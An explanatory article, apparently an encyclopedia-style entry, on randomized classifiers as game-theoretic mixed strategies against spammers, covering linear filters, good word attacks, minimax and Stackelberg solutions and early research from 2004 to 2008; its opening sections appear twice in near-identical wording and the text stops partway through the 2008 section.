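# Randomized classifiers as mixed strategies in adversarial classification games

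## Filters, spammers and mixed strategies

A randomized classifier draws its decision rule from a probability distribution, so the same input can receive different labels on different occasions. Since 2006 researchers have proposed such classifiers as a defence for spam filters, malware detectors and other systems whose opponents study the decision rule and then change their inputs to get past it. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide. Game theorists call a random choice of this kind a mixed strategy. An attack tailored to one rule can fail when the classifier draws another, but the classifier sometimes draws a rule that sorts ordinary input worse than the best rule available.

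Much of the early work concerned e-mail, and a spam filter facing a single spammer is enough to introduce the concepts.

### How a linear filter decides

A filter first turns each message into a list of numbers, called features, that record what the message contains. For example, a feature might be 1 if the subject line is all in capitals and 0 if it isn't. A linear filter gives each feature xᵢ a weight wᵢ and flags the message as spam if its score, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, is at least a fixed threshold t.

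SpamAssassin, the Apache project's free spam filter, works this way. Its features are tests on the headers and text of a message, and each test carries a positive or negative number of points. According to SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the program adds up the points of all the tests that apply and marks the message as spam if the total reaches the threshold, which is 5.0 by default. A perceptron, a simple learning algorithm that adjusts the weights of a linear rule when the rule misclassifies an example, set a large block of the points, according to comments in the default score file.

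A filter's false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of spam that it accepts. Raising the threshold for flagging a message lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. Each threshold, with the pair of rates it yields, is called an operating point.

The right spam threshold depends on who bears the mistakes. SpamAssassin's documentation describes 5.0 as "quite aggressive", fine for a single user, and suggests a setting such as 8.0 or 10.0 for an internet provider. The notes to the accuracy graphs for version 3.2.0 recommend a threshold at which false positives are much rarer than false negatives, because most people find losing a legitimate message far more serious than receiving a spam message. The default weights are tuned for roughly one false positive in 2,500 legitimate messages.

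### Evasion

All these rates are for mail that nobody has altered to get past the filter. The error rate on such mail is called the clean error. A filter can have a very low clean error and still be nearly useless against a spammer who has studied it.

A hypothetical filter flags any message that scores 5.0 or more as spam. A spam message contains the phrase "act now" (2.5 points), a link to a shop (2.0) and a subject line in capitals (1.5), so it scores 6.0 and is flagged. Some words typical of office correspondence carry −0.5 points each. If the spammer adds three of them in small print at the bottom, the score falls to 4.5 and the message goes through. The advertisement is intact, and the recipient probably never notices the extra words.

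This is a good word attack. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, define good words as words common in legitimate e-mail and rare in spam. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, counted the method among the most common techniques spammers used. It is a form of evasion, which means changing a malicious input so that an already trained classifier accepts it. Tampering with the training data is a separate kind of attack.

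To choose good words, the spammer has to know something about the filter's weights, but keeping the weights secret offers only limited protection. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) gave efficient algorithms for reverse engineering linear classifiers well enough to construct messages that evade them. An operator who runs one linear filter for long enough should therefore expect spammers to find a way around it, and may wonder whether adding a second filter would help.

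### Two filters and one spammer

Suppose the operator has two filters, A and B, which look at different features. A spammer is preparing to send 10,000 copies of an advertisement and must pick one way of rewriting it for the whole campaign. Copies written to evade A always pass A, but B catches 90% of them. Copies written to evade B always pass B, but A catches 60% of them. The numbers are invented. The table gives the share of the campaign that each filter stops.

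| | Copies written to evade A | Copies written to evade B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0% | 60% |
| Filter B | 90% | 0% |

This is a game in the technical sense, with two players, a list of choices for each, and a payoff for every combination of choices. A pure strategy is one definite choice, such as "always run A" or "write every copy to evade B". A player's best response is the choice that gives them the highest payoff, given what the other player does.

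If the operator runs A, the spammer's best response is to evade A, and nothing gets stopped. The operator's best response is then to switch to B, which catches 90%. The spammer then evades B, the operator goes back to A, and the cycle repeats. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone, so this game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies.

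If the spammer knows which filter the operator uses, neither filter A nor filter B alone guarantees catching any of the campaign. The spammer risks losing 90% of the campaign by always evading A and 60% by always evading B, so always evading B limits the loss to 60%. This leaves a wide gap between the 0% that the operator can guarantee catching and the 60% limit that the spammer can guarantee.

The operator can choose the filter at random for each incoming message, using A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. This is a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over pure strategies. The operator stops a copy written to evade A only if B is chosen and catches it, which happens with probability 0.9(1 − p). For a copy written to evade B, the probability is 0.6p. The spammer, who may well know p, sends whichever copy is less likely to be stopped.

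As p grows, the first quantity falls from 90% to nothing and the second climbs from nothing to 60%. The smaller of the two is therefore at its largest where they meet:

0.9(1 − p) = 0.6p, so 0.9 = 1.5p, so p = 0.6.

An operator who uses filter A 60% of the time and filter B 40% of the time stops 36% of the campaign, whether the spammer rewrites it to evade A or B. An even split would stop 45% of the copies that evade A but only 30% of those that evade B, so the spammer would send copies that evade B.

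A gets the larger share of the work even though B has the better catch rate. A catches only 60% of the copies written to evade B, so it has to run more often to make evading B as unattractive to the spammer as evading A.

The same method works for any game of this size. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, advise looking first for a pair of pure strategies that forms an equilibrium and, if there is none, equalizing payoffs as above. The spammer's strategy can be found the same way. If the spammer evades A with probability q and B otherwise, filter A stops 0.6(1 − q) of the mail and filter B stops 0.9q. These are equal at q = 0.4, where both are again 0.36. A spammer who evades A in 40% of campaigns and B in 60% therefore loses 36% of the mail on average, whatever the operator does.

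So the operator can guarantee at least 36% and the spammer can guarantee at most 36%, and the gap has closed. John von Neumann's minimax theorem establishes that it always closes in a finite two-player zero-sum game, one in which each player's gain is exactly the other's loss, once both sides may randomize. The number at which the two guarantees meet is the value of the game. (In the filter game the stopped and delivered shares add up to 100% rather than to zero, but Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, notes that games with a constant sum are effectively equivalent.)

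The two mixed strategies together form a Nash equilibrium. Against a spammer who splits campaigns 40/60, the operator would stop 36% with A alone, B alone, or any mixture, so the operator gains nothing directly by choosing 60/40. The reason to keep that split is that the spammer could exploit any other.

### When the spammer moves second

A Nash equilibrium suits players who choose at the same time, but a spammer usually studies the filter an operator has deployed and then responds. A game with this order of moves is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes the commitment before choosing. The leader may commit to a mixed strategy, in which case the follower learns the probabilities but not the outcome of any particular draw.

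The order of moves makes no difference in the two-filter game. The derivation of 60/40 already assumed that the spammer knows p, so announcing p gives the spammer no advantage. Conitzer explains that the same holds for all two-player zero-sum games, because the best mixed strategy to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy of the simultaneous game.

Committing first can be an advantage when the two players' interests are not exactly opposed. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, completely analysed such games for mixed strategies over finitely many choices. They found that the leader's equilibrium payoffs, as a set, are at least as high as in the simultaneous game.

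A small change to the example shows where the advantage of committing publicly comes from. Suppose each delivered copy of the version that evades B does recipients 2 units of harm, and each delivered copy of the other version does 1, while the spammer earns the same from both. If both players choose simultaneously, the operator still uses 60/40, the spammer evades A in four campaigns out of seven, and the harm averages 0.91 per copy sent. If the operator instead commits publicly to 61/39, evading A becomes slightly better for the spammer, because 35.1% of those copies are stopped, against 36.6% of the other version. The spammer then sends only the milder version, and the harm falls to about 0.65 per copy sent.

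Committing to exactly 60/40 minimizes the harm from the milder version, at 0.64, but leaves the spammer indifferent between the two versions. If the spammer chooses the other version, the harm doubles to 1.28. *Pure or Unstable*, a June 2026 paper, shows that this fragility is normal.

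## Filters, spammers and mixed strategies

A randomized classifier draws its decision rule from a probability distribution, so the same input can receive different labels on different occasions. Since 2006, researchers have proposed such classifiers as a defence for spam filters, malware detectors and other systems whose opponents study the decision rule and change their inputs to get past it. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide. Game theorists call a random choice of this kind a mixed strategy. An attack tailored to one rule can fail when the classifier draws another, but the classifier sometimes draws a rule that sorts ordinary input worse than the best rule available.

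Much of the early work concerned e-mail, and a spam filter facing a single spammer is enough to introduce the concepts.

### How a linear filter decides

A filter first turns each message into a list of numbers, called features, that record what the message contains. For example, a feature might be 1 if the subject line is all in capitals and 0 if it isn't. A linear filter gives each feature xᵢ a weight wᵢ and flags the message as spam if its score, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, is at least a fixed threshold t.

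SpamAssassin, the Apache project's free spam filter, uses tests on a message's headers and text as its features. Each test carries a positive or negative number of points. According to SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the program adds up the points of all the tests that apply and declares the message spam if the total is at least the threshold, which is 5.0 by default. According to comments in the default score file, a perceptron determined a block of these points. A perceptron is a simple learning algorithm that adjusts the weights of a linear rule when the rule gets an example wrong.

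A filter's false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of spam that it accepts. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. Each threshold, together with its pair of rates, is an operating point.

The right spam threshold depends on whom the filter's mistakes affect. SpamAssassin's documentation describes 5.0 as "quite aggressive", fine for a single user, and suggests about 8.0 or 10.0 for an internet provider. The notes to SpamAssassin's accuracy graphs for version 3.2.0 recommend a threshold at which false positives are much rarer than false negatives, on the grounds that most people consider losing a legitimate message far more serious than receiving a stray advertisement. The developers weighted the default scores to produce roughly one false positive in 2,500 legitimate messages,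 or 0.04%.

### Evasion

All these rates apply to mail that nobody has altered to get past the filter. The error rate on such mail is called the clean error. A filter can have a very low clean error and still be nearly useless against a spammer who has studied it.

Suppose a filter flags any message that scores 5.0 or more. A spam message contains the phrase "act now" (2.5 points), a link to a shop (2.0) and a subject line in capitals (1.5), so it scores 6.0 and the filter flags it. Some words typical of office correspondence subtract 0.5 points each. If the spammer adds three of them in small print at the bottom, the score falls to 4.5 and the message gets through. The advertisement is intact, and the recipient probably never notices the extra words.

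In a good word attack, a spammer adds good words to a message. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, define these as words that are common in legitimate e-mail and rare in spam. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, counted the method among the most common techniques spammers used. It is a kind of evasion, which means changing a malicious input so that an already trained classifier accepts it. Tampering with the training data is a separate kind of attack.

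To choose good words, the spammer has to know something about the filter's weights, but keeping them secret gives only limited protection. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gives efficient algorithms for reverse engineering a linear classifier well enough to construct messages that beat it. An operator who runs one linear filter for long enough should therefore expect spammers to find a way around it, and may consider whether adding a second filter would help.

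### Two filters and one spammer

Suppose the operator has two filters, A and B, which use different features. A spammer must choose one way of rewriting an advertisement for a campaign of 10,000 copies. Copies written to evade A always pass A, but B catches 90% of them. Copies written to evade B always pass B, but A catches 60% of them. These numbers are invented. The table gives the share of the campaign that each filter stops.

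| | Copies written to evade A | Copies written to evade B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0% | 60% |
| Filter B | 90% | 0% |

This is already a game in the technical sense, with two players, a list of choices for each, and a payoff for every combination of choices. A pure strategy is one definite choice, such as "always run A" or "write every copy to evade B". A player's best response is the choice that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the other player does.

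If the operator runs A, the spammer's best response is to evade A, and every copy arrives. The operator's best response is then to switch to B, which catches 90%. The spammer then evades B, the operator returns to A, and the cycle repeats. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone, so this game has none in pure strategies.

If the spammer knows which filter the operator uses, neither filter A nor filter B alone guarantees catching any spam. The spammer can lose up to 90% of the campaign by always evading A and up to 60% by always evading B, so a cautious spammer can limit the loss to 60% by always evading B. This leaves a wide gap between the 0% that the operator can guarantee catching and the 60% that the spammer can guarantee as a maximum loss.

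The operator can also draw the filter at random for each incoming message, using A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. This is a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over pure strategies. The operator stops a copy written to evade A only if the draw is B and B catches it, which happens with probability 0.9(1 − p). The operator stops a copy written to evade B with probability 0.6p. The spammer, who may well know p, sends whichever copy is less likely to be stopped.

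As p grows, the first quantity falls from 90% to nothing and the second climbs from nothing to 60%. The smaller of the two is therefore at its largest where they meet:

0.9(1 − p) = 0.6p, so 0.9 = 1.5p, so p = 0.6.

An operator who uses filter A 60% of the time and filter B 40% of the time stops 36% of the campaign, whichever filter the spammer rewrites it to evade. An even split would stop 45% of the copies that evade A but only 30% of those that evade B, so the spammer would send copies that evade B.

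The mixed strategy uses A more often than B, even though B has the better catch rate. A catches only 60% of the copies written to evade B, so it has to be used more often to make evading B as unattractive as evading A.

The method is general for games of this size. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, advise looking first for a pair of pure strategies that forms an equilibrium, and they solve games without one by equalizing payoffs as above. The same method gives the spammer's strategy. If the spammer evades A with probability q and B otherwise, filter A stops 0.6(1 − q) of the mail and filter B stops 0.9q. Both again equal 0.36 at q = 0.4. A spammer who evades A in 40% of campaigns and B in the other 60% therefore loses 36% of the mail on average, whatever the operator does.

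So the operator can guarantee stopping at least 36%, the spammer can guarantee losing at most 36%, and the gap has closed. John von Neumann's minimax theorem establishes that it always closes in a finite two-player zero-sum game, one in which each player's gain is exactly the other's loss, once both sides may randomize. The number at which the two guarantees meet is the value of the game. (In the filter game the stopped and delivered shares add up to 100% rather than to zero, but Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, notes that games with a constant sum are effectively equivalent.)

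The two mixed strategies together form a Nash equilibrium. Against a spammer who splits campaigns 40/60, the operator would stop 36% with A alone, B alone or any mixture of the two, so the operator's own payoff gives no reason to prefer 60/40. The operator keeps to that split because the spammer could exploit any other.

### When the spammer moves second

A Nash equilibrium suits players who choose at the same time, but a filter's operator usually moves first, and the spammer then studies the filter and responds. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes the commitment before choosing. The leader may commit to a mixed strategy, in which case the follower learns the probabilities but not the outcome of any particular draw.

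The order of play makes no difference in the two-filter game. The derivation of 60/40 already assumed a spammer who knows p, so announcing p doesn't help the spammer. Conitzer explains that the same holds for all two-player zero-sum games, where the best mixed strategies to commit to are also the equilibrium strategies of the simultaneous game.

Committing first can be an advantage when the two players' interests are not exactly opposed. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, found that the leader's set of equilibrium payoffs is at least as high as the same player's set of Nash equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game.

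The operator can gain by committing to a mix when the two versions of the spam do different amounts of harm. Now suppose that each delivered copy does 1 unit of harm if it is the version that evades A and 2 units if it is the version that evades B, while the spammer earns the same from both. If both players choose simultaneously, the operator still uses a 60/40 mix, the spammer evades A in four campaigns out of seven, and the harm averages 0.91 per copy sent. If the operator can instead commit to 61/39, it stops 35.1% of the copies that evade A and 36.6% of the copies that evade B, so evading A becomes slightly better for the spammer. The spammer then sends only the milder version, and the average harm falls to about 0.65.

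Committing to exactly 60/40 would bring the harm down to 0.64, but it leaves the spammer indifferent, so this works only if the spammer chooses the version that the operator prefers. If the spammer chooses the other version, the harm doubles to 1.28. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) shows that this fragility is the normal case. In a finite game whose payoffs follow no special pattern, the leader's best commitment is either a stable pure strategy or a mixed strategy that small deviations in the follower's response can upset. Zero-sum games do follow a special pattern, and the original 36% holds however the spammer settles the tie. In other games, an operator is better off committing to a mix slightly away from the exact optimum, which in this example raises the harm by about one per cent.

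### What the draw costs on ordinary mail

Nothing so far has counted the legitimate mail. Suppose filter A flags 0.2% of it by mistake and filter B flags 0.6%. A legitimate message meets A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, so the mixture's false positive rate is

0.6 × 0.2% + 0.4 × 0.6% = 0.12% + 0.24% = 0.36%.

For any number of classifiers and any kind of clean error, if the operator draws classifier i with probability pᵢ, and classifier i has clean error εᵢ, the randomized classifier has clean error p₁ε₁ + p₂ε₂ + …. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) uses this expression for the error of a randomized scheme when nobody is attacking. This weighted average is never smaller than the smallest εᵢ, so on unaltered input a random draw never beats always using the best classifier in the mix.

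Randomizing can raise the clean error above that of the best single classifier available. Here, counting only false positives, the increase is 0.16 percentage points, since the mixture flags 36 out of 10,000 legitimate messages and A alone would flag 20. The increase is zero only when every classifier in the mixture has the same clean error as the best one. In an example from *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021), mixing two classifiers leaves the clean error at 1/4 and lowers the adversarial risk from 1 to 3/4. Adversarial risk is the expected error when an attacker may alter every input within a permitted range.

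In the spam example, randomizing stops more spam but also blocks more legitimate mail, so the operator has to weigh one against the other. With equal volumes of spam and legitimate mail, moving from A alone to the 60/40 mixture stops 3,600 more spam messages for every 16 extra false positives, or 225 for each one. An operator who would accept 225 or more pieces of spam to save one legitimate message should therefore run A alone, even though it stops nothing from this spammer. An operator with a lower figure should randomize. Intermediate mixtures have the same ratio. At 80/20, for example, the operator can count on stopping 18% of the spam, which is 1,800 messages, for 8 extra false positives. The best policy therefore switches directly from A alone to the 60/40 mixture when the operator's figure falls below 225.

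The comparison also assumes that the tailored campaign actually comes. The extra false positives occur every day, attack or no attack.

### Secrecy, voting and random draws

People new to randomized filters often mistake them for filters with secret weights or committees of filters that vote. The two-filter example helps distinguish the three.

If an operator always runs filter A but keeps it secret, the filter at first resembles a random one to the spammer, who doesn't know its weights. That uncertainty fades because each delivered or blocked message is a labelled example of what A does. Vorobeychik and Li proved that if a defender can learn a classifier efficiently, an attacker can also reverse engineer it efficiently, to any desired precision. The attacker runs the same kind of learning algorithm with the filter's decisions as labels, and a perfect fit exists because the filter belongs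 to the class of rules being searched. In their experiments with two common types of spam classifier, trained on e-mail from the Enron corpus, the prediction essentially held, and more strongly for the better learning algorithm.

A voting ensemble averages the outputs of several classifiers or takes a vote among them. It uses no randomness, so the same message always gets the same label. Averaging the scores of two linear filters gives another linear filter, with averaged weights, which a spammer can study like any other. Unlike a random draw, voting lets the classifiers correct each other's errors. If three filters each err on 3% of messages, and never on the same message, their majority vote makes no mistakes, while a random draw among them still errs on 3%.

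The operator in the example could also flag a message whenever either filter does. Against the two rewritings in the table, this rule stops 90% and 60%, well above 36%, with a false positive rate between 0.6% and 0.8%, depending on how much the two filters' false positives overlap. But the combination is also a fixed rule, a third pure strategy, and the table has no column for copies written against it. A spammer who faced it would try to write copies that pass both filters.

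Such copies would defeat the random draw as well. Vorobeychik and Li note more generally that an input every member misclassifies always succeeds, whatever the probabilities, but add that it isn't clear how hard such inputs are to find. In the example, these copies would add a column of zeros to the table, and the value of the game would drop from 36% to zero. The case for randomizing holds only if the spammer can't write them, or if they cost so much (by garbling the advertisement, for instance) that the campaign is no longer profitable.

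A mixed strategy requires a random draw, and its effect depends on how often the operator draws. If the operator draws afresh for each message, as the 36% assumes, the spammer can learn the probabilities from test messages but not which filter the next message will meet. However, the spammer can then benefit from repetition. A message written to evade A that B would catch gets through whenever the draw lands on A, so a spammer who sends it to the same person three times delivers it at least once with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%.

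If the operator instead draws one filter each morning and keeps it all day, sending the same copy again is pointless. But the spammer can now spend the first hour sending test copies to their own mailboxes. If a copy written to evade B fails to arrive, the day's filter must be A, and the spammer can send the rest of the campaign in the version that evades A, all of which arrives. Conitzer distinguishes, for games in general, between committing to a mixed strategy and picking at random which pure strategy to commit to. In the second case the follower sees the result before moving, so the leader gains nothing over committing to the best pure strategy, which here stops 0%. Against a spammer who can't run tests, the daily draw still stops 36% on average, but a campaign written to evade A arrives complete on 60% of days and loses nine tenths of its copies on the others.

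## 2004 to 2006: the first spam-filtering games and the first suggestion to randomize

The first games between spam filters and spammers did not involve randomization. Naive Bayes, then the standard learning method for spam filters, had worked well until spammers began inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Engineers then had to repair the filters by hand, and spammers found new tricks. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modeled this contest as a game because they wanted a filter that could work out the spammer's best move and adjust to it automatically.

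### Payoffs and disguises

One player in their game is the filter and the other is the spammer. For each message, the filter gains something if its label is right, loses something if it's wrong, and pays a fee for every feature that it measures. (The fees are negligible for e-mail, so the spam experiments left that part of the model untested.) The spammer gains when a spam message gets through, pays for every change to it, and can't touch legitimate mail. For a single message the payoffs are

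filter: value of the label to the filter − cost of the features measured

spammer: value of the label to the spammer − cost of the changes

Each player wants the highest average payoff over all mail. The game isn't zero-sum, because a false positive lowers the filter's payoff without raising the spammer's, and the effort of disguising spam lowers the spammer's payoff without raising the filter's. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each player knows all the other's costs and gains, but admitted that this is unlikely in practice.

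The filter starts out as ordinary naive Bayes, a linear filter that adds up a score for each word. The score is the logarithm of how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate mail, and the threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The spammer has to bring the total down to the threshold at the lowest cost, and Dalvi and colleagues called the result the minimum cost camouflage.

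Suppose a message scores 2.0 over the threshold, and the spammer can lower the score by 1.2 with the word "syntax", by 1.1 with "workshop", or by 0.5 with any of several others. If every added word costs 1, the lowest-cost way past the filter is to add "syntax" and "workshop", for a total of 2. The spammer does this if getting the message through is worth more than 2, and otherwise sends the message unchanged. When words differ in cost, finding the lowest-cost combination is a version of the knapsack problem, which has no known fast exact solution. Dalvi and colleagues rounded the scores to a grid as fine as they needed and solved the rounded problem step by step.

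### The filter's reply

The filter now moves, knowing how the spammer disguises messages. When a message x′ arrives, the adapted filter no longer uses the probability that a spammer would have written x′ from scratch. It uses the probability that x′ is what the spammer ended up sending:

P(x′ arrives | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every original x that the spammer would send as x′

For a sales pitch containing "syntax" and "workshop", the sum includes a term for the same pitch without those two words, which a spammer is much more likely to have written. The filter compares this sum with the probability of x′ among legitimate mail and picks the label with the higher expected payoff. It can't check every possible original message, but Dalvi and colleagues proved that undoing one change at a time gives a lower bound on the part of the sum that comes from disguised messages. The bound worked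 well enough in their tests.

They ran those tests on two collections of e-mail. Ling-Spam holds 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, and Email-Data holds 642 legitimate messages and 789 spam. The spammer gained 20 for each spam message that got through. It lost 1 for each added word in the first scenario and 0.1 for each added character in the second. In the third, it could only swap words for synonyms and lost 1 per swap. The filter gained 1 for each correct label and lost 1 for each missed spam message and 10, 100 or 1,000 for each false positive. The table gives the Ling-Spam errors at a false-positive penalty of 10.

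| Spam in the test | Plain naive Bayes: spam missed / legitimate flagged | Adapted filter: spam missed / legitimate flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94 / 2 | not reported |
| Added words | 481 / 2 | 93 / 0 |
| Added words, priced by length | 477 / 2 | 94 / 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 / 2 | 164 / 1 |

A spammer who could add 20 words got every message past plain naive Bayes, and the adapted filter returned losses to their level before the attack. At a penalty of 1,000, both filters were more cautious, and the adapted filter missed 164 messages with added words and 229 with synonyms. On Email-Data, where more than half the mail is spam, the attack made the average payoff of plain naive Bayes negative.

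These numbers are impressive, but the adapted filter faced exactly the spammer it was built for. The empty cell in the table matters because the filter can fail against a spammer who behaves differently. Suppose a lazy spammer sends an unaltered message that plain naive Bayes would flag and that 20 words could have disguised. The formula gives this message probability zero as spam, because it assumes the spammer would have altered it, so the adapted filter lets it through. Dalvi and colleagues noticed that legitimate messages that look like spam also get through, which reduces false positives. But by the formula, the adapted filter would accept all 387 of the unaltered spam messages that plain naive Bayes caught.

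So the two filters are much like A and B in the earlier example, where each stops what the other lets through. Choosing between them at random with equal probability would stop about 40% of the spam whether or not the spammer added words, at least until the spammer found a message that passes both. Dalvi and colleagues didn't consider choosing at random.

### Why they did without an equilibrium

They did let the game run for more rounds. In each round the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and disguised the spam to get past that model, and the filter then adapted again. On Ling-Spam, when the spammer disguised messages by adding words, the adapted filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but play never converged, and the filter's payoff alternated between two values.

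The good words caused this. Once the spammer had added them to most of the spam, the retrained model no longer counted them as signs of legitimate mail, so the spammer dropped them. After a round of spam without them, the model counted them as signs of legitimate mail again, and the spammer went back to using them.

Dalvi and colleagues had reasons for accepting this back-and-forth instead of computing a Nash equilibrium. They stated a theorem for one special case, in which the spammer can make each possible change either at a cost of 1 or not at all. In that case a Nash equilibrium always exists, and the time a computer needs to find it grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of possible messages. But finding it requires the exact probability of every possible message, which neither player has. They left out the proof for lack of space and didn't say whether the equilibrium is pure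 or mixed.

The general case is much worse. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible messages, and a filter labels each one as spam or legitimate, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible filters. Five features already allow about 4.3 billion. The best known algorithms for games that aren't zero-sum could also take time exponential in the number of strategies.

Their other objection was that equilibrium strategies, pure or mixed, assume an opponent who plays optimally, which real spammers don't. The objection has some force because their game isn't zero-sum. It would be weak in a zero-sum game, where the operator has a guarantee (36% in the earlier example) that holds however badly the spammer plays. Their game carries no such guarantee.

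They therefore had the players take turns, each giving a best response to the other's last move. Every filter in the sequence is fixed, and a player adapts by replacing one pure strategy with another. They left open whether the game has an equilibrium in general. Work from 2009 onwards found conditions under which such games have an equilibrium with fixed weights.

### Senders and users

Androutsopoulos, Magirou and Vassilakis (2005), in *A Game Theoretic Model of Spam E-Mailing*, instead model a game between people who send spam and people who use e-mail, and predict which strategies the two communities will eventually adopt. Techdirt's *Perfecting Spam Filtering Using Game Theory* (2005), apparently about the same work, describes the payoffs. Each kind of filtering error carries a penalty, and a spam message that gets through is a loss for the user and a gain for the spammer.

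The filter stands between the two communities and isn't a player in the game. Androutsopoulos and colleagues used the model to decide how aggressive the filter should be. When a player represents a whole community, a mixed strategy doesn't require any individual to randomize. If 30% of recipients open doubtful messages and the rest delete them, a spammer faces the same odds as against one recipient who opens them at random 30% of the time. Even a mixed equilibrium between senders and users would therefore describe how people's habits vary, and it would be compatible with a single fixed filter.

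A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Investigation of the Effect of Human Interactive Proofs on Spam* (Vassilakis, Androutsopoulos and Magirou, 2007), added tests that a person can pass and a program can't. The extended model predicts that making these tests widely available would reduce the volume of spam and make e-mail more useful to legitimate users. This result again concerns the tools people have, not how the filter chooses its rule.

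### Moving the boundary at random

The spammer in the 2004 game knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek thought this unrealistic and gave their attacker only a test account behind the filter. Against two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, the attack typically took between 9,000 and 261,000 test messages, depending on the filter and the word list. More than half of the disguises it found were within 17% of the minimum adversarial cost. Lowd and Meek ended by asking how well such attacks would work against classifiers that are noisy or keep changing.

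In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) suggested deliberately making a filter noisy. The paper surveys attacks on learning systems, with network intrusion detection as the running example. Random thresholds had already appeared in digital watermarking, and Barreno and colleagues cite a 1998 analysis in which random thresholds increase the number of probes an attacker needs to remove a watermark.

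Barreno and colleagues' argument takes up two short paragraphs and mostly concerns tampering with training data, which they call a causative attack, rather than evasion. In a targeted attack of this kind, the attacker wants the system to accept one particular input and supplies training examples until the decision boundary, the line between accepted and rejected inputs, has moved past that input. Because only that input matters, a small shift of the boundary can decide whether the attack succeeds. They reasoned that the attack takes more work if the boundary's placement is partly random and the attacker gets imperfect feedback.

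The argument depends on the condition about feedback. In a hypothetical example, a filter has a threshold of 5.0, an attacker wants to get a message with a score of 6.0 through, and each poisoned training example raises the threshold by 0.01, so the attacker needs about 100 examples. Now the operator adds a random offset between −0.5 and +0.5 to the threshold and keeps it. An attacker who can't test the result has to allow for the worst offset and needs about 150 examples to be sure. An attacker who can test after each example stops when the message gets through, which takes about 100 examples on average, so the offset gains the operator nothing. Barreno and colleagues didn't say how often the system should redraw the boundary, which would also affect what the attacker can learn from a test.

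Their table of defences also lists randomization against targeted exploratory attacks. These attacks leave the training data alone and look for a malicious input that the system already accepts, so they are close to evasion. The text contains no separate argument for this entry.

Barreno and colleagues warned that randomization "also will increase the learner's base error rate", and called the right amount of randomization an open problem. The error rate stays the same only if every boundary that might be drawn is as accurate as the best one on ordinary input, and larger shifts in the boundary will usually increase the error more.

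They also described all their proposed defences as speculative, and the one attack they analysed mathematically was against a detector with no randomness. That detector accepts any input within a fixed distance R of the average of its training data, and it retrains on whatever it accepts. The attacker places inputs at the edge of the accepted region, on the side facing the target, so that the average moves towards the target. If the detector starts with N ordinary examples, moving the average by D times R takes at least N(e^D − 1) attack inputs. With 1,000 initial examples, moving it by 3R therefore takes at least 19,000 attack inputs, even if the attacker supplies all the new data.

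Barreno and colleagues gave no corresponding bound for a boundary that moves at random, and they didn't calculate how much extra work or how many extra errors a given amount of randomness would cause. They also didn't formulate the proposal as a game, with payoffs and a best distribution to draw from, although they cited the game of Dalvi and colleagues and recommended using more game theory. The first formal support for randomizing came in 2008, with an analysis of drawing SpamAssassin's weights at random.

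## 2008: drawing SpamAssassin's weights at random

*Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2008) works out how a random boundary changes a spammer's payoff and then tests the idea on SpamAssassin. It takes the payoffs from the game of Dalvi and colleagues and the random boundary from Barreno and colleagues, who suggested it in 2006. Biggio, Fumera and Roli knew of no one who had pursued the suggestion since.

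Biggio and colleagues reduced the game to a single round. The operator trains a filter on unaltered mail, and the spammer then disguises each message in the best way available or leaves it unchanged. The filter never adapts, so the operator's only protection is what the spammer doesn't know. They compared a spammer who knows which filter is running with one who knows every filter the operator might have drawn and the probability of each, but not which one was drawn.

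They counted as randomness anything that keeps the spammer from knowing a setting of the filter exactly, such as a private set of training mail or the random starting weights of a neural network. Drawing one filter and keeping it secret therefore counts as randomizing, just as drawing a new one for each message does. In a single round the two are equivalent, because the spammer has no chance to test the filter.

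### What the spammer can expect to earn

As in the 2004 game, the spammer gains G when a message gets through and pays W(x, x′) to turn message x into x′. A flagged message gains nothing. When the filter is a random variable, the spammer has to work with the average:

expected payoff of x′ = G × P(the drawn filter accepts x′) − W(x, x′)

The spammer sends the version with the highest expected payoff. The original message is always one of the options, and it costs nothing.

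Biggio and colleagues compared this estimate with the spammer's true payoff against the filter that the operator drew. If that filter accepts x′, the true payoff is G − W(x, x′), and the spammer's estimate is too low because the probability of acceptance is below 1. If the filter flags x′, the true payoff is −W(x, x′), and the estimate is too high.

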